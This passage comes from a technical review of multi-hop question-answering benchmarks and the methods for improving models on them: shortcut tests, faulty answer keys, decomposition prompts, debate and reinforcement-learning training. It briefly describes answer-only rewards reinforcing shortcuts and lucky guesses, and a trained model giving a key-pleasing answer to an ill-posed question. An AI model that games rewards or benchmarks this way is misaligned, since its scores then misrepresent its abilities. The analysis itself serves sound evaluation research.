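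The same team designed MuSiQue to block these routes. Trivedi and colleagues rejected first questions that a model could answer without a passage, and second questions that a model could answer with the bridge entity blanked out. About three-quarters of first questions passed. When they repeated both checks on the finished benchmark with newly trained models, 87.7% of first questions and 79.0% of second questions passed, so about one second question in five still had a shortcut. The models in these checks date from 2021 or earlier. Current models remember far more, so the check for remembered answers offers much less protection now.

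Removing the distractors weakens the other protection, the filter on second questions. That filter used ten passages, several of which could contain a plausible wrong answer. A model given only the gold passages, on Dane and Eldon, can probably answer the question by looking for a county. Gold-only scores are therefore more open to shortcuts than scores with distractors. Some of the accuracy that models lose when researchers add distractors may come from shortcuts that no longer work rather than from overlooked passages.

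Models can still take shortcuts when the facts are invented. Wu and colleagues asked their models two-hop questions about edited passages, along with the sub-questions that make up each one. GPT-4 missed at least one sub-question for 18% of the two-hop questions it answered correctly, and GPT-3.5 did so for 57%. Lucky guesses or unclearly worded sub-questions may explain some of these cases, but the models are unlikely to have remembered the answers.

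### Removing one piece of evidence at a time

*REALHOP* applies this kind of test to current models. Tao and colleagues take the questions that a model answers correctly with all the passages, then ask them again with the gold evidence deleted for one hop at a time. The behavioral necessity rate (BNR) is the share of deletions that make the answer wrong, averaged over questions. A two-hop question contributes 50% if the model still answers it correctly without the first passage but not without the second. A BNR of 100% would mean that the model never answered correctly when any hop's evidence was missing.

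| Average of three 2026 models | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with all passages (%) | 87.4 | 81.2 | 88.6 |
| Correct without the evidence for one hop (%) | 65.4 | 69.7 | 74.5 |
| Correct without a similar amount of background (%) | 87.3 | 81.5 | 89.1 |
| BNR (%) | 27.4 | 16.6 | 17.0 |

Deleting background text made almost no difference, so the losses come from the missing evidence. But on all three benchmarks, most correct answers stayed correct when a supposedly necessary fact was removed.

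Shortcuts like the bonobo one can't fully explain the MuSiQue result. If the answer appears only in the last gold passage and the model doesn't already know it, deleting that passage will make the model answer wrongly unless it guesses correctly, whatever shortcuts it takes on the earlier hops. The BNR would then be at least 1/2 for two-hop questions, 1/3 for three-hop questions and 1/4 for four-hop questions, or about 41% for this sample's mix. The measured BNR was only 27.4%, so the models must often have remembered the answer, found it in another passage or guessed it. The HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA figures are harder to interpret because the researchers deleted only the gold sentences in those datasets and left the rest of each paragraph in place.

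FRAMES is an extreme case. With the full text, the three models answered about 98% of 81 FRAMES questions correctly, but the BNR was only 7% to 8%. This fits Tran and Kiela's view that FRAMES largely tests world knowledge.

A low BNR doesn't mean that memory has inflated the score by a similar amount. A model may use the passage it is given and answer from memory only when that passage is missing. The prompt in these tests also told the models to give only an answer, which discouraged them from replying that the evidence was incomplete. The invented-name test measures the inflation more directly, and the newer models' scores fell by only about two points on it. Although these models could often have answered MuSiQue questions from memory, they seldom needed to.

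Tao and colleagues add complete false paths to the text to remove the remaining shortcuts. In the original path, Evan Hale's son wrote "Winter Letters", which is on display at the Harbor Museum. In the false path, Hale's nephew wrote "Cedar Pages", which is on display at the West Museum. A reader who looks only for a manuscript in a museum now has two candidates and must check the family relation to choose between them. The researchers build such paths for every hop.

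| Average on 73 MuSiQue questions | Original | Invented names | Invented names and false paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six older models, correct (%) | 65.5 | 58.8 | 19.5 |
| Three 2026 models, correct (%) | 94.9 | 93.0 | 82.8 |
| Three 2026 models, BNR (%) | 23.3 | 57.9 | 91.3 |

The false paths lowered the newer models' scores by ten points and the older models' scores by 39. GPT-4o fell from 68.5% to 16.4%. On the full set of 790 rewritten questions, the newer models scored between 68.5% and 83.5%, and about two-thirds of their wrong answers were the endpoint of a false path. Faulty answer keys explain few of these errors, because people who checked 100 of the rewritten questions accepted 98.

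These losses are an upper estimate of how much shortcuts had raised the original scores, because a false path also makes the task harder for a reader who takes no shortcuts. It adds text to check, and its wrong relation closely resembles the right one. Still, invented names lowered scores by only two points, which suggests that weak distractors inflate newer models' MuSiQue scores more than memory does.

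The same method produces a much wider spread of scores in long texts. The researchers placed true and false paths in documents of roughly 11,000 to 575,000 tokens and tested 16 models on 216 questions. Claude Opus 5 answered 82.6% correctly, GPT-5.6 Sol 64.5%, and the lowest-scoring model, Kimi K2.6, 26.1%. The same models scored between 58.3% and 72.2% on the multiple-choice questions from the benchmark that supplied the documents. Scores on the new questions still spanned 59 points in multiple-choice form, so the change to open answers doesn't fully explain the wider spread. People accepted all 50 of the new questions they checked, so nearly all the errors should be genuine model errors. But length, distractors and chains of reasoning all contribute to them.

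### Correct answers that lose the point

Some answer keys are wrong. One HotpotQA question asks in which river people can see a large African bovine bathing in the Mwabvi Wildlife Reserve. The passages state that buffalo bathe in the Mwabvi river, so a model that joins the facts correctly will answer "Mwabvi river", but the listed answer is "Buffalo". Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, found this error while checking 15 benchmarks by hand.

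In other cases the key is right but too narrow. Another HotpotQA question is which Mexican and American film actress Ethel Houbiers voices in French, and the key is "Salma Hayek Pinault". A model that answers "Salma Hayek" scores 0 on exact match and 0.8 on F1.

A question can also have several right answers or none. Tao and colleagues found seven defective questions in a sample of 80 from MuSiQue. One asks for the child of Mahmoud Mirza's father. The answer key is Ahmad Shah Qajar, but all nine models answered Mahmoud Mirza, who also fits the description. Another asks which team the BBC African Footballer of the Year for 2017 plays for. The key is the Egyptian national team, but models answered with the player's club, which is equally valid. Keys for such questions can also go out of date when a player changes clubs. A third question asks when three carmakers opened factories in the United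 States. The key is 1981, so the answer "early 1980s" is marked wrong.

Such faults are more common in multi-hop questions built from single-hop ones, because each can contain a fault from any of its parts. If 2% of single-hop questions are defective, nearly 8% of four-hop chains will contain at least one defect. Trivedi and colleagues tried to limit this by dropping single-hop questions for which none of five trained models gave even a partly correct answer. Crowd workers later discarded about 8% of the chains because two mentions of a bridge entity referred to different things.

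Missing evidence is harder to detect. MuSiQue has a second version in which half the questions lack a needed passage. One of its designers judged whether 50 questions from this version could be answered from the text, and agreed with the official label on 45. The other five may be questions labelled answerable that lack some of the evidence, or questions labelled unanswerable that can still be answered from other passages.

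Human scores reflect these faults as well as human mistakes. The crowd workers' F1 scores of 78.0 to 84.5 on the three benchmarks come from the most common of three people's answers. Using whichever of the three answers is closest to the key raises the scores to 91.8 on HotpotQA, 89.0 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 88.6 on MuSiQue. On MuSiQue, therefore, at least one person often matched the key better than the majority did. Neither score is a limit on what a model can achieve. Careless answers lower the majority score, and correct answers that the key doesn't allow lower both.

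### Exact match and judged accuracy

*CofCA* reports three scores for the same models on the same questions. For one score, GPT-4-turbo judges whether the model's answer means the same as the one in the answer key.

| GPT-4's answers | Exact match (%) | F1 | Model judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 69.9 | 82.3 | 74.8 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 59.7 | 67.4 | 64.8 |
| MuSiQue | 57.3 | 65.4 | 63.9 |
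| Edited passages, two hops | 53.1 | 62.8 | 57.6 |

The judged score was about 5 to 7 points higher than exact match. F1 was higher still in every row, because even wrong answers can earn partial credit. These differences are much smaller than the 17 points that Zarrinkia and colleagues found between exact match and their combined method for Llama-3.3-70B. A model that answers in full sentences loses more under exact match than one that gives only a name, so no fixed correction applies to every study.

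A judge can't correct for a wrong answer key because it compares the answer with that key. It would still reject "Mwabvi river" when the key is "Buffalo".

### How much error remains after correction

The best estimate for HotpotQA comes from the "platinum" benchmarks of Vendrow and colleagues, cleaned sets of questions on which a perfect score should be possible. They gave 250 HotpotQA questions to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model missed. They removed 66 questions as ambiguous or badly written, corrected six wrong keys, and added acceptable alternatives to many others, such as "Salma Hayek" for "Salma Hayek Pinault". They scored 24 models and model settings from January 2025 or earlier on the remaining 184 questions.

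Those models averaged 2.3 errors each, an error rate of 1.3%. OpenAI's o1 at two settings and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet made none, while the weakest model, Mistral Small, made ten. The researchers attribute 91% of the errors on the original 250 questions to the benchmark, which implies that each model had missed about 26 of them on average, or 10%. Equivalent wordings had already counted as correct, so strict matching doesn't explain the fall from 10% to 1.3%.

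The researchers reviewed only questions that a model had missed, so the cleaning may have removed some hard but valid questions along with the faulty ones, and may have left in faulty questions where every model's answer matched the key. They judged each one they reviewed by hand, which protects valid questions better than *NovelHopQA*'s stated rule of discarding every missed question. The 1.3% error rate is probably an upper estimate for the gold-only condition, because any distractors in the prompts would only have made the questions harder. But the benchmark often doesn't require joining facts, so the result doesn't show that these models combined facts correctly 98.7% of the time.

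The estimate for MuSiQue is rougher. After seven defective questions were removed from a sample of 80, the three newer models in *REALHOP* averaged 94.9% on the remaining 73. If they had missed all seven, their accuracy on the 80 would have been about 87%, almost the same as the 87.4% they scored on the full set of 790. On that assumption, about two-thirds of their errors came from defective questions. About 9% of the questions in the sample were defective, which is close to the rate chemists found in ChemKGMultiHopQA.

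About 5% of answers were still wrong after this correction, or 7% with invented names. There were so few questions that the margin of error is five or six points either way. Both cases included distractors, so the error rate with only the gold passages may be lower. But when the text contained complete false paths, 17% of answers were wrong, even though every needed fact was there.

Faulty questions and strict scoring can't account for all the errors of small models. Even with lenient scoring, Llama 3.1 8B would miss about 45% of two-hop MuSiQue questions in the gold-only tests by Zhang and colleagues. If faulty questions accounted for nine of those percentage points, the remaining errors would still cover more than a third of the questions.

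## Prompts, decomposition and shorter contexts

Researchers have tried to reduce errors in small models without retraining the models, by having them split the question into steps, giving them less text, or having them check their answers. Most of these tests use retrieved passages rather than gold evidence. If a method also changes what the system retrieves, a higher score may reflect better retrieval rather than better reading.

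### Splitting the question into steps

Self-Ask, which Press and colleagues introduced along with the compositionality gap, has the model write and answer follow-up questions before it answers the original one.

Zarrinkia and colleagues use a more formal version of this idea. Because KET-RAG's text describes entities and their relations, they have the model write the question as a query in SPARQL, a language for searching databases of linked facts. Names that begin with a question mark are variables, which stand for unknown values. A suitable query for the question about Lloyd Dane would be:

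```
SELECT ?county WHERE {
  ?driver name "Lloyd Dane" .
  ?driver birthplace ?town .
  ?town inCounty ?county .
}
```

No database runs this query. The model works through it in a single response:

1. It writes the query, using at most four lines of this kind and plain English names for the relations.
2. It goes through the lines in order and looks in the text for the value of each variable. Here it would fill in Eldon as the town and then look for Eldon's county.
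3. It gives the value of the last variable as its answer, or replies "I don't know" if the text doesn't contain the answer.

These steps add about 100 to 200 tokens to the response. The researchers also tested a prompt for writing sub-questions in plain English, to see whether the formal language matters. Every prompt came with the same retrieved text, so differences between the scores below can't come from retrieval.

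| Model and prompt | HotpotQA (%) | 2WikiMultiHopQA (%) | MuSiQue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary | 67.0 | 31.4 | 23.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SPARQL | 70.6 | 45.6 | 28.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, plain sub-questions | 75.6 | 52.6 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, ordinary | 78.0 | 48.8 | 35.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, SPARQL | 80.2 | 61.0 | 43.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, plain sub-questions | 79.8 | 56.4 | 38.2 |

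Splitting the question helped both models on every benchmark, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on SPARQL. The 8B model scored 5 to 8 points higher with plain sub-questions than with SPARQL, perhaps because writing formal queries was an extra burden. About 13% of its responses lacked a valid query, compared with 7% for the 70B model, which did slightly better with SPARQL.

Part of the gain came from fewer abstentions. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the SPARQL prompt cut the 8B model's abstentions from 46.0% to 21.6%. The model was right on 58% of the questions it attempted with either prompt, so its whole gain came from attempting more. The 122 extra attempts produced 71 extra correct answers, so they weren't blind guesses. On MuSiQue, however, most of the extra answers were wrong. The 70B model, by contrast, abstained almost as often as before on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but its accuracy on the questions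 it attempted rose from 75% to 88%.

*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) compares a model's direct answer with the answer it reaches through sub-questions, without giving it any passages. The sub-questions don't supply facts that the model lacks, but they can help it recognise when to say "I don't know".

Zarrinkia and colleagues didn't test their prompts with gold evidence, but in the chemistry experiments, a similar instruction raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 22 points when the model was given only the gold passages. Splitting the question can therefore reduce the errors a model makes even with the correct evidence, at least if the model would otherwise answer directly.

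### Giving the model less text

Repeating the context or pointing to the gold documents can help a model notice a passage, but both leave all the text in the prompt. Zarrinkia and colleagues instead remove about 60% of it, from roughly 10,000 tokens to 4,000, with a method they call graph-walk compression. It uses the knowledge graph that KET-RAG has already built and needs no further model calls:

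1. A program looks for entities whose names match words in the question, such as Lloyd Dane.
2. It follows links in the graph from those entities, up to three links away. It could reach Eldon in one step and Miller County in two.
3. It adds other entities that appear in the same pieces of text as the ones it has reached.
4. It fills the 4,000 tokens with descriptions and passages, giving priority to the entities closest to the question.

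The effect depended on both the model and the prompt. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, compared with the full text.

| Model and prompt | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, ordinary | −3.4 | −1.0 | −4.2 |
| 8B, SPARQL | +6.0 | +10.2 | +1.8 |
| 70B, ordinary | +1.2 | +4.8 | +4.6 |
| 70B, SPARQL | −0.6 | −1.2 | −1.6 |

Zarrinkia and colleagues suggest that a small model needs a plan to use the shorter text, while a larger one does not. The 70B model with the SPARQL prompt did not improve, but its losses were small and it read far less text.

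The researchers also compared the graph walk with a simpler method, which keeps the pieces of text most similar to the question. With 4,000 tokens and the SPARQL prompt, the 8B model scored 3 to 9 points higher with the graph walk. One likely reason is that ranking text by similarity to the question can miss passages needed for later hops. With the ordinary prompt, the simpler method did slightly better.

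Compression did not transfer well to LightRAG, the other graph-based system they tested. With the SPARQL prompt, it lowered the 70B model's score from 82.0% to 64.8% on HotpotQA, from 67.4% to 50.2% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 47.0% to 36.6% on MuSiQue. The researchers write that compression hurt every configuration, but the 8B model with the ordinary prompt gained three points on 2WikiMultiHopQA. They attribute the difference between the systems to the way KET-RAG separates central from peripheral text when it builds its graph, which lets the walk find the relevant parts. LightRAG does not make this separation. They have not yet tested this explanation by removing the separation from KET-RAG. The SPARQL prompt raised both models' scores on all three benchmarks when used with LightRAG's full text.

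### Choosing the prompt by question type

The 70B model did better with SPARQL on questions that follow a chain of entities, and with plain sub-questions on simple comparisons. Zarrinkia and colleagues therefore added a routing step, in which the 8B model first labels each question as bridge, comparison or inference. Bridge questions get the SPARQL prompt and the others get plain sub-questions. If the model abstains, it tries again with the other prompt.

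With routing and compression, the 8B model scored 79.8% on HotpotQA, 64.8% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 35.6% on MuSiQue. The 70B model with the ordinary prompt and full text scored 78.0%, 48.8% and 35.2%. The 8B model's lead on 2WikiMultiHopQA is large, but its leads on HotpotQA and MuSiQue are nine and two questions out of 500, so those results are effectively ties. Its scores may also be slightly inflated, because the researchers based the routing rule on results from the same questions.

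On MuSiQue, plain sub-questions brought the 8B model to 37.0%, enough to match the larger model without routing or compression. The larger model also benefits from routing. With the full text, it reached 82.4%, 66.4% and 47.0%, so it was still 11 points ahead of the 8B model on MuSiQue.

Routing cut the small model's abstentions on MuSiQue from 52.0% to 6.2%. As a result, the model answered 58% of the questions wrongly, up from 24% with the ordinary prompt. If a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, the routed system could be worse despite its higher accuracy.

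Its main advantage is price. The 8B model cost $0.05 per million tokens and the 70B model $0.59. Counting only the supplied text, one 8B call with 4,000 tokens costs about a thirtieth as much as a 70B call with 10,000, or about a fifteenth if the 8B model needs a second call.

### Searching and reasoning with a program

Some methods change the search as well as the prompt. IRCoT, introduced by Trivedi and colleagues, alternates between writing a reasoning step and using that step to search for more passages.

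In *Retrieval is Cheap, Show Me the Code*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) have a model turn the question into a short Python program. Their system, PyRAG, gives the program two functions, one that retrieves passages and one that has a language model answer a question from them. In one example, the question is whether the director of *Inception* or the director of *Jurassic Park* was born earlier. The program finds the first director's name, stores it in a variable and inserts it into a search for that person's date of birth. It then does the same for the second director and gives all four results to the model to compare.

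Python can also do the final calculation. To work out how old Virginia Bruce was when she starred in *Let Freedom Ring*, the program retrieves the years 1939 and 1910 and subtracts the second from the first. If the program crashes, the model receives the error message and corrects the code. If a search step returns "unknown", the system repeats it with ten passages instead of five.

The table shows exact match for Qwen2.5 models without extra training.

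| Method | HotpotQA, 7B (%) | HotpotQA, 72B (%) | 2WikiMultiHopQA, 7B (%) | 2WikiMultiHopQA, 72B (%) | MuSiQue, 7B (%) | MuSiQue, 72B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 28.9 | 36.8 | 18.9 | 30.4 | 4.7 | 10.6 |
| Self-Ask | 30.2 | 48.2 | 21.5 | 32.5 | 6.8 | 11.8 |
| IRCoT | 32.7 | 50.9 | 24.8 | 35.8 | 9.1 | 14.2 |
| PyRAG | 34.0 | 52.0 | 33.4 | 44.4 | 11.8 | 16.9 |

PyRAG scored highest throughout, but the 72B results need independent confirmation. On each dataset, the 72B model adds almost exactly the same number of points to Self-Ask, IRCoT and PyRAG: about 18 on HotpotQA, 11 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 5 on MuSiQue. Separate experiments would rarely agree so closely, so these figures are weak evidence about how the gains depend on model size.

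In all of these tests, the methods search Wikipedia and each retrieves different passages. PyRAG's lead therefore comes from both better searching and better use of what it finds, and the researchers ran no test with gold evidence to separate the two.

A version of PyRAG was also trained with reinforcement learning, starting with the agent that answers from the passages, because every other step depends on it. The planning and decomposition agents were trained next. With the 7B model, exact match rose to 40.5% on HotpotQA, 49.4% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 20.7% on MuSiQue. These scores reflect the training of all three agents, so they don't show how much the answering agent contributed.

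Shi and colleagues then examined 100 wrong HotpotQA answers. In the main text, they attribute about half to missing passages and only about 5% to faulty programs. Most of the rest were due to wrong intermediate answers that affected later steps or refusals at the end. In a figure caption, however, they attribute about 95% of failures to the answering agent. The two accounts are compatible only if the 95% includes answers the agent gave without the needed passage.

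Because the program records every intermediate result, some failures are easy to locate. In one case, the program correctly established that Northwestern University and Middlebury College are both private, but the model answered "No" when asked whether both were private. This is a clear combination failure that a single line of Python could have prevented. In another case, the system failed to identify a city, stored "unknown" as its name and then searched for the population of "unknown".

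### Checking and debating answers

Candussio (2026), in *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness*, tested self-checking on HotpotQA questions with two answer options, giving models only the gold passages. Each model had to choose an answer immediately, then wrote a comment on whether its choice was right, and chose again after reading the comment. On bridge questions, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 49.8% to 91.9%, and four other small models reached 81% to 90%.

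A random guess would be right half the time, so Llama made almost no use of the evidence in its first answers. Much of the gain probably comes from letting the model reason in writing, as in the chemistry experiments. But Candussio reports that the three steps also beat an ordinary chain of thought, which is better evidence that checking also helps.

*Where Reasoning Diverges* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests a form of debate with the gold passages supplied among distractors. In one example, three copies of Qwen3-8B are asked to name the paternal grandfather of Arthur Gore, 2nd Earl of Arran. All three correctly trace his father and grandfather, but two continue up the family tree and name a more distant ancestor, so a majority vote would choose the wrong man.

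Their method looks for the first point of disagreement:

1. Each copy writes its own solution, and the model splits the solutions into separate claims.
2. The model finds the first claim on which the copies conflict, and the copies debate only the reasoning up to that point.
3. The model proposes a corrected claim with supporting quotations. The system accepts it only if the quotations appear word for word in the passages and the claim still concerns the person and relation in the question.
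4. The copies solve the question again, starting from the accepted claim, and repeat the process if they still disagree.

In the example, all three copies then gave the right grandfather. Across the ten open models that Gao and colleagues tested, accuracy on MuSiQue averaged 53.4% with a chain of thought, 54.1% with a vote over three solutions, 57.4% with ordinary debate and 62.3% with the new method. Since the evidence was always present, these gains come from better use of the text. Without a gold-only condition, we can't tell whether the models found more of the passages or combined them better.

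### Gains for small and large models, and their cost

Checking helped smaller models more. The table compares the smallest and largest model that Gao and colleagues tested in each family.

| Model | Chain of thought, MuSiQue (%) | New debate method (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.4 | 55.0 | 9.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 60.6 | 62.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.6 | 63.4 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.8 | 64.2 | 3.4 |
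| Qwen3.5-4B | 57.3 | 76.0 | 18.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56.7 | 71.3 | 14.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.0 | 44.0 | 12.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 54.0 | 60.6 | 6.6 |

(The Qwen3.5 scores appear to come from only 150 questions, so they are less certain than the others.)

Plain sub-questions show the same pattern. They raised the 8B Llama model's MuSiQue score by 13.4 points and the 70B model's by only 3.0. SPARQL, by contrast, helped the 70B model more than the 8B model on that benchmark, presumably because a model must be able to write a good query to benefit from one.

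The methods differ greatly in how much computation they need. The SPARQL prompt needs one model call, and compression reduces the computation for that call. PyRAG averages 3.7 calls per question, compared with one for an ordinary search-and-answer system. Ordinary debate takes nine calls. In the new method, a single disagreement requires at least 11: three solutions, one call to find the conflict, three debate turns, one correction and three new solutions. Splitting the solutions into claims takes further calls.

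Some of the benefit of debate may therefore come from the extra computation. When Tran and Kiela gave every approach the same 1,000-token reasoning budget, a single call averaged 41.8% across four models and two benchmarks, and debate averaged 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the averages were 42.6% and 42.0%. Although these were tests of world knowledge, the results suggest that a fair test of debate should compare it with a single call given the same budget.

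### Whether reasoning models still benefit

Gao and colleagues switched off the thinking modes of the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, so their results don't show whether debate helps a model that already reasons at length. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a more useful comparison in *PAR²-RAG*, although only with retrieved text. Their system first plans several searches from the question and combines the results, then alternates between drafting an answer and searching for whatever is missing. The researchers compared the full system with IRCoT and with the planned searches alone. The table shows average accuracy on four multi-hop benchmarks, including MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA.

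| Model writing the answer | IRCoT (%) | Planned searches only (%) | Full system (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 78.7 |
| o3, a reasoning model | 72.9 | 81.5 | 81.6 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | 63.0 | 71.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | 67.5 | 80.3 | 82.3 |

Built-in reasoning seems to replace much of what the step-by-step stage provides. The stage added 6.2 points for GPT-4.1 but only 0.1 for o3. For GPT-5.2, it added 4.7 points with reasoning off and 2.0 with reasoning on. GPT-5.2 also did better with reasoning on and only the planned searches than with reasoning off and the full system.

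Better searching still helped. The full system led IRCoT by 8.7 points with both GPT-4.1 and o3. With GPT-5.2, its lead grew from 13.0 to 14.8 points with reasoning enabled. Li and colleagues suggest that finding a broad set of evidence matters more as the reader gets stronger. In their main experiments, the full system found every required document for only 46% of MuSiQue questions, so missing evidence could explain many of the remaining errors.

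Tran and Kiela also found limited value in splitting up the reasoning. They tested several versions of Gemini on four-hop MuSiQue questions without capping reasoning tokens. A single call usually did slightly better than a planned series of calls, and newer versions did better than older ones with both approaches.

The newest models have little room to improve on ordinary MuSiQue questions when they are given the passages, so a better prompt can't help them much. Tao and colleagues' versions, which add false paths, would better test decomposition and answer checking because even the newest models still get some of them wrong.

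## Training models to use the evidence

Training changes the model rather than the prompt. As with a new prompt, a higher score is clear evidence of better reading only if the model receives the same passages before and after the change.

### Learning from worked answers

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example answers. *RAFT* (Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on questions with gold passages and distractors. GPT-4 wrote the example answers, quoting the relevant passages and then reasoning to a conclusion. One question asks where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The example answer quotes one passage that links the family to the Oberoi Group and another that places the group's head office in Delhi.

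With retrieved passages, the trained model scored 35.3% on HotpotQA and the original model scored 0.03%. The researchers attribute the original model's low score partly to its style of answering, which didn't match the answer key. A model fine-tuned on the same kind of questions and answers but without passages is a fairer comparison, because it could learn the style, and it scored 4.4%. Training with passages but without written reasoning gave 25.6%, so the passages account for about 21 points of the improvement over the 4.4% model and the reasoning for about 10 more.

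Some of that improvement may come from memory, because the researchers left the gold passages out of some training examples to make the model memorise the answers. This training makes sense for a company that always searches the same documents, but it makes the result weaker evidence that the model got better at reading passages.

### How reinforcement learning favours better attempts

Reinforcement learning doesn't need example answers with reasoning, only a way to score the model's own attempts. Most recent work on long texts uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which repeats these steps:

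1. The model receives a question and a long text that contains the gold passages and many distractors.
2. It writes several attempts, often eight, each with its reasoning and a final answer.
3. A program or a judge model gives each attempt a reward, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. The program compares each reward *r*<sub>i</sub> with the others in the group by calculating the advantage *A*<sub>i</sub> = (*r*<sub>i</sub> − mean) / standard deviation.
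5. An update makes the words of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those of attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

If two of eight attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Researchers therefore often discard questions that a model always or never answers correctly.

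Rewarding only the final answer can reinforce shortcuts, because training makes everything the model did in a successful attempt more likely. If a model answers "Miller County" to the Lloyd Dane question only because the text mentions no other county, training makes that kind of guess more likely.

### LoongRL

In *LoongRL*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made multi-hop questions harder by hiding them in long texts, a method they call KeyChain. They took questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue and added documents until each text was about 16,000 tokens long. They then scattered pairs of random codes through the text. The model starts from a given code and follows each code to the one paired with it until it reaches the real question. Other chains of codes lead to the wrong questions.

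The training set has 7,500 of these puzzles, 7,500 ordinary multi-hop questions in long texts, and about 6,000 retrieval and mathematics problems. An attempt scores 1 if its final answer contains the reference answer or is contained in it, and 0 otherwise. This rule accepts "Miller County, Missouri" when the reference answer is "Miller County", but as written it would also accept "County".

The table shows accuracy for two Qwen2.5 models. For the third column, the researchers replaced the puzzles with the same number of ordinary multi-hop questions.

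| Test | 7B, before (%) | 7B, ordinary questions only (%) | 7B, full training (%) | 14B, before (%) | 14B, full training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 69.5 | 80.3 | 83.1 | 74.0 | 82.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 50.5 | 84.7 | 91.1 | 60.5 | 93.3 |
| MuSiQue | 34.0 | 58.5 | 65.6 | 36.5 | 67.5 |
| NarrativeQA | 44.5 | 53.0 | 58.4 | 48.5 | 63.4 |
| QASPER | 46.0 | 54.5 | 63.6 | 46.0 | 64.5 |

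These tests supply the text, so better searching can't explain the gains. The 7B model gained 23.5 points on average. It gained about three-quarters as much without the puzzles. The researchers didn't test the models with only the gold passages, so the scores don't show whether the models got better at finding the facts in the text or at combining them.

Longer written reasoning probably accounts for some of the improvement. The models' responses got longer during training, and another 14B model, trained to imitate DeepSeek R1's long reasoning, averaged 64.9% on the same tests, between the original 14B model's 53.1% and LoongRL's 74.2%. But the 7B model's average fell to 31.2% after imitation training.

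The models may also have learned what kind of answer is marked correct on these benchmarks. One question asks for the primary destination of the space missions that Gary L. Bennett worked on, but those missions (Voyager, Galileo and Ulysses) had different destinations. The trained model acknowledges this but answers "the Sun", because the passage on Ulysses describes studying the Sun as its primary mission. Wang and colleagues present this as an example of careful checking. A more careful reader might have replied that the question has no single answer, but a reward based only on the final answer would give that reply no credit.

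### Whether the gains carry over

LoongRL's gains carried over to some tests that were not among its training sources. The 7B model gained 14 points on NarrativeQA, which has questions about books and film scripts, and 18 on QASPER, which has questions about research papers. It also improved from 42.4% to 57.2% on NarrativeQA texts of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, several times longer than its training texts. On LongBench v2, a harder set of multiple-choice questions about long documents, it improved only from 31.2% to 36.2%, and its score on the multi-document questions fell slightly.

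Models that already reason at length gain much less from the same data. In *Beyond Reward Engineering*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on LoongRL's published puzzles and tested them on the five datasets in the table above. The 4B model improved from 62.6% to 66.8%, the 8B model from 62.9% to 66.5% and the 30B model from 66.5% to 68.4%. Xu, Zhang and colleagues didn't repeat LoongRL's full training programme, so the training method may explain part of the difference in gains.

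None of these studies tested its trained models on multi-hop questions about invented people or places. The closest test is GraphWalks, which Xu and colleagues used. The model has to follow links in an artificial network listed in the prompt, so memorised facts can't help. Training on LoongRL's puzzles changed the three models' scores by less than a point, even though the puzzles also require following links. Training on Xu and colleagues' own data, drawn from eight kinds of task, changed the scores by −1.3 to +1.8 points. So much of what the models learned doesn't seem to be a general ability to follow chains. Tao and colleagues' questions, built from MuSiQue with invented names and false paths, would be a better test because they are written as ordinary text.

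### Rewarding the evidence as well as the answer

A reward based only on the final answer gives little guidance when a question needs many facts. Suppose a model finds each of four needed passages 30% of the time, independently, and can't guess the answer. It finds all four in 0.8% of attempts, so about 94% of groups of eight attempts contain no right answer, and the model learns nothing from them. An attempt that finds three passages gets the same reward as one that finds none. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) cites a proof of a similar result from the work on LongRLVR, another training method, which adds a reward for identifying the right parts of the text.

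In *LongTraceRL*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reward a model for naming the entities along the chain. To make 2,815 eight-hop questions, they followed links between Wikipedia articles and had a language model write a question for each path. A search agent then tried to answer the questions. The researchers used the pages the agent read but did not cite as the hardest distractors, and filled the rest of each 128,000-token text with pages from its search results that it never opened.

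A wrong answer earns nothing. A right answer earns

*r* = 0.7 + 0.3 × *e*/*e*<sub>max</sub>,

where *e* is the share of the gold entities that the attempt names and *e*<sub>max</sub> is the highest share in its group. If one right attempt names all eight entities and another names four, they earn 1 and 0.85. The model can therefore still learn from a group in which every answer is right.

This reward is meant to discourage lucky answers. In one example, a model correctly answers "Moroccan-Swedish" but reaches that answer through the song "Love Game" instead of "Just Dance". An answer-only reward would give this attempt full credit.

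The researchers also trained each model on the same questions with an answer-only reward, which isolates the effect of rewarding entities. The table shows the average score across five long-text benchmarks and the score on FRAMES, the multi-hop benchmark of the five.

| Model | Average, before | Average, answer only | Average, answer and entities | FRAMES, before | FRAMES, answer only | FRAMES, answer and entities |
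|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
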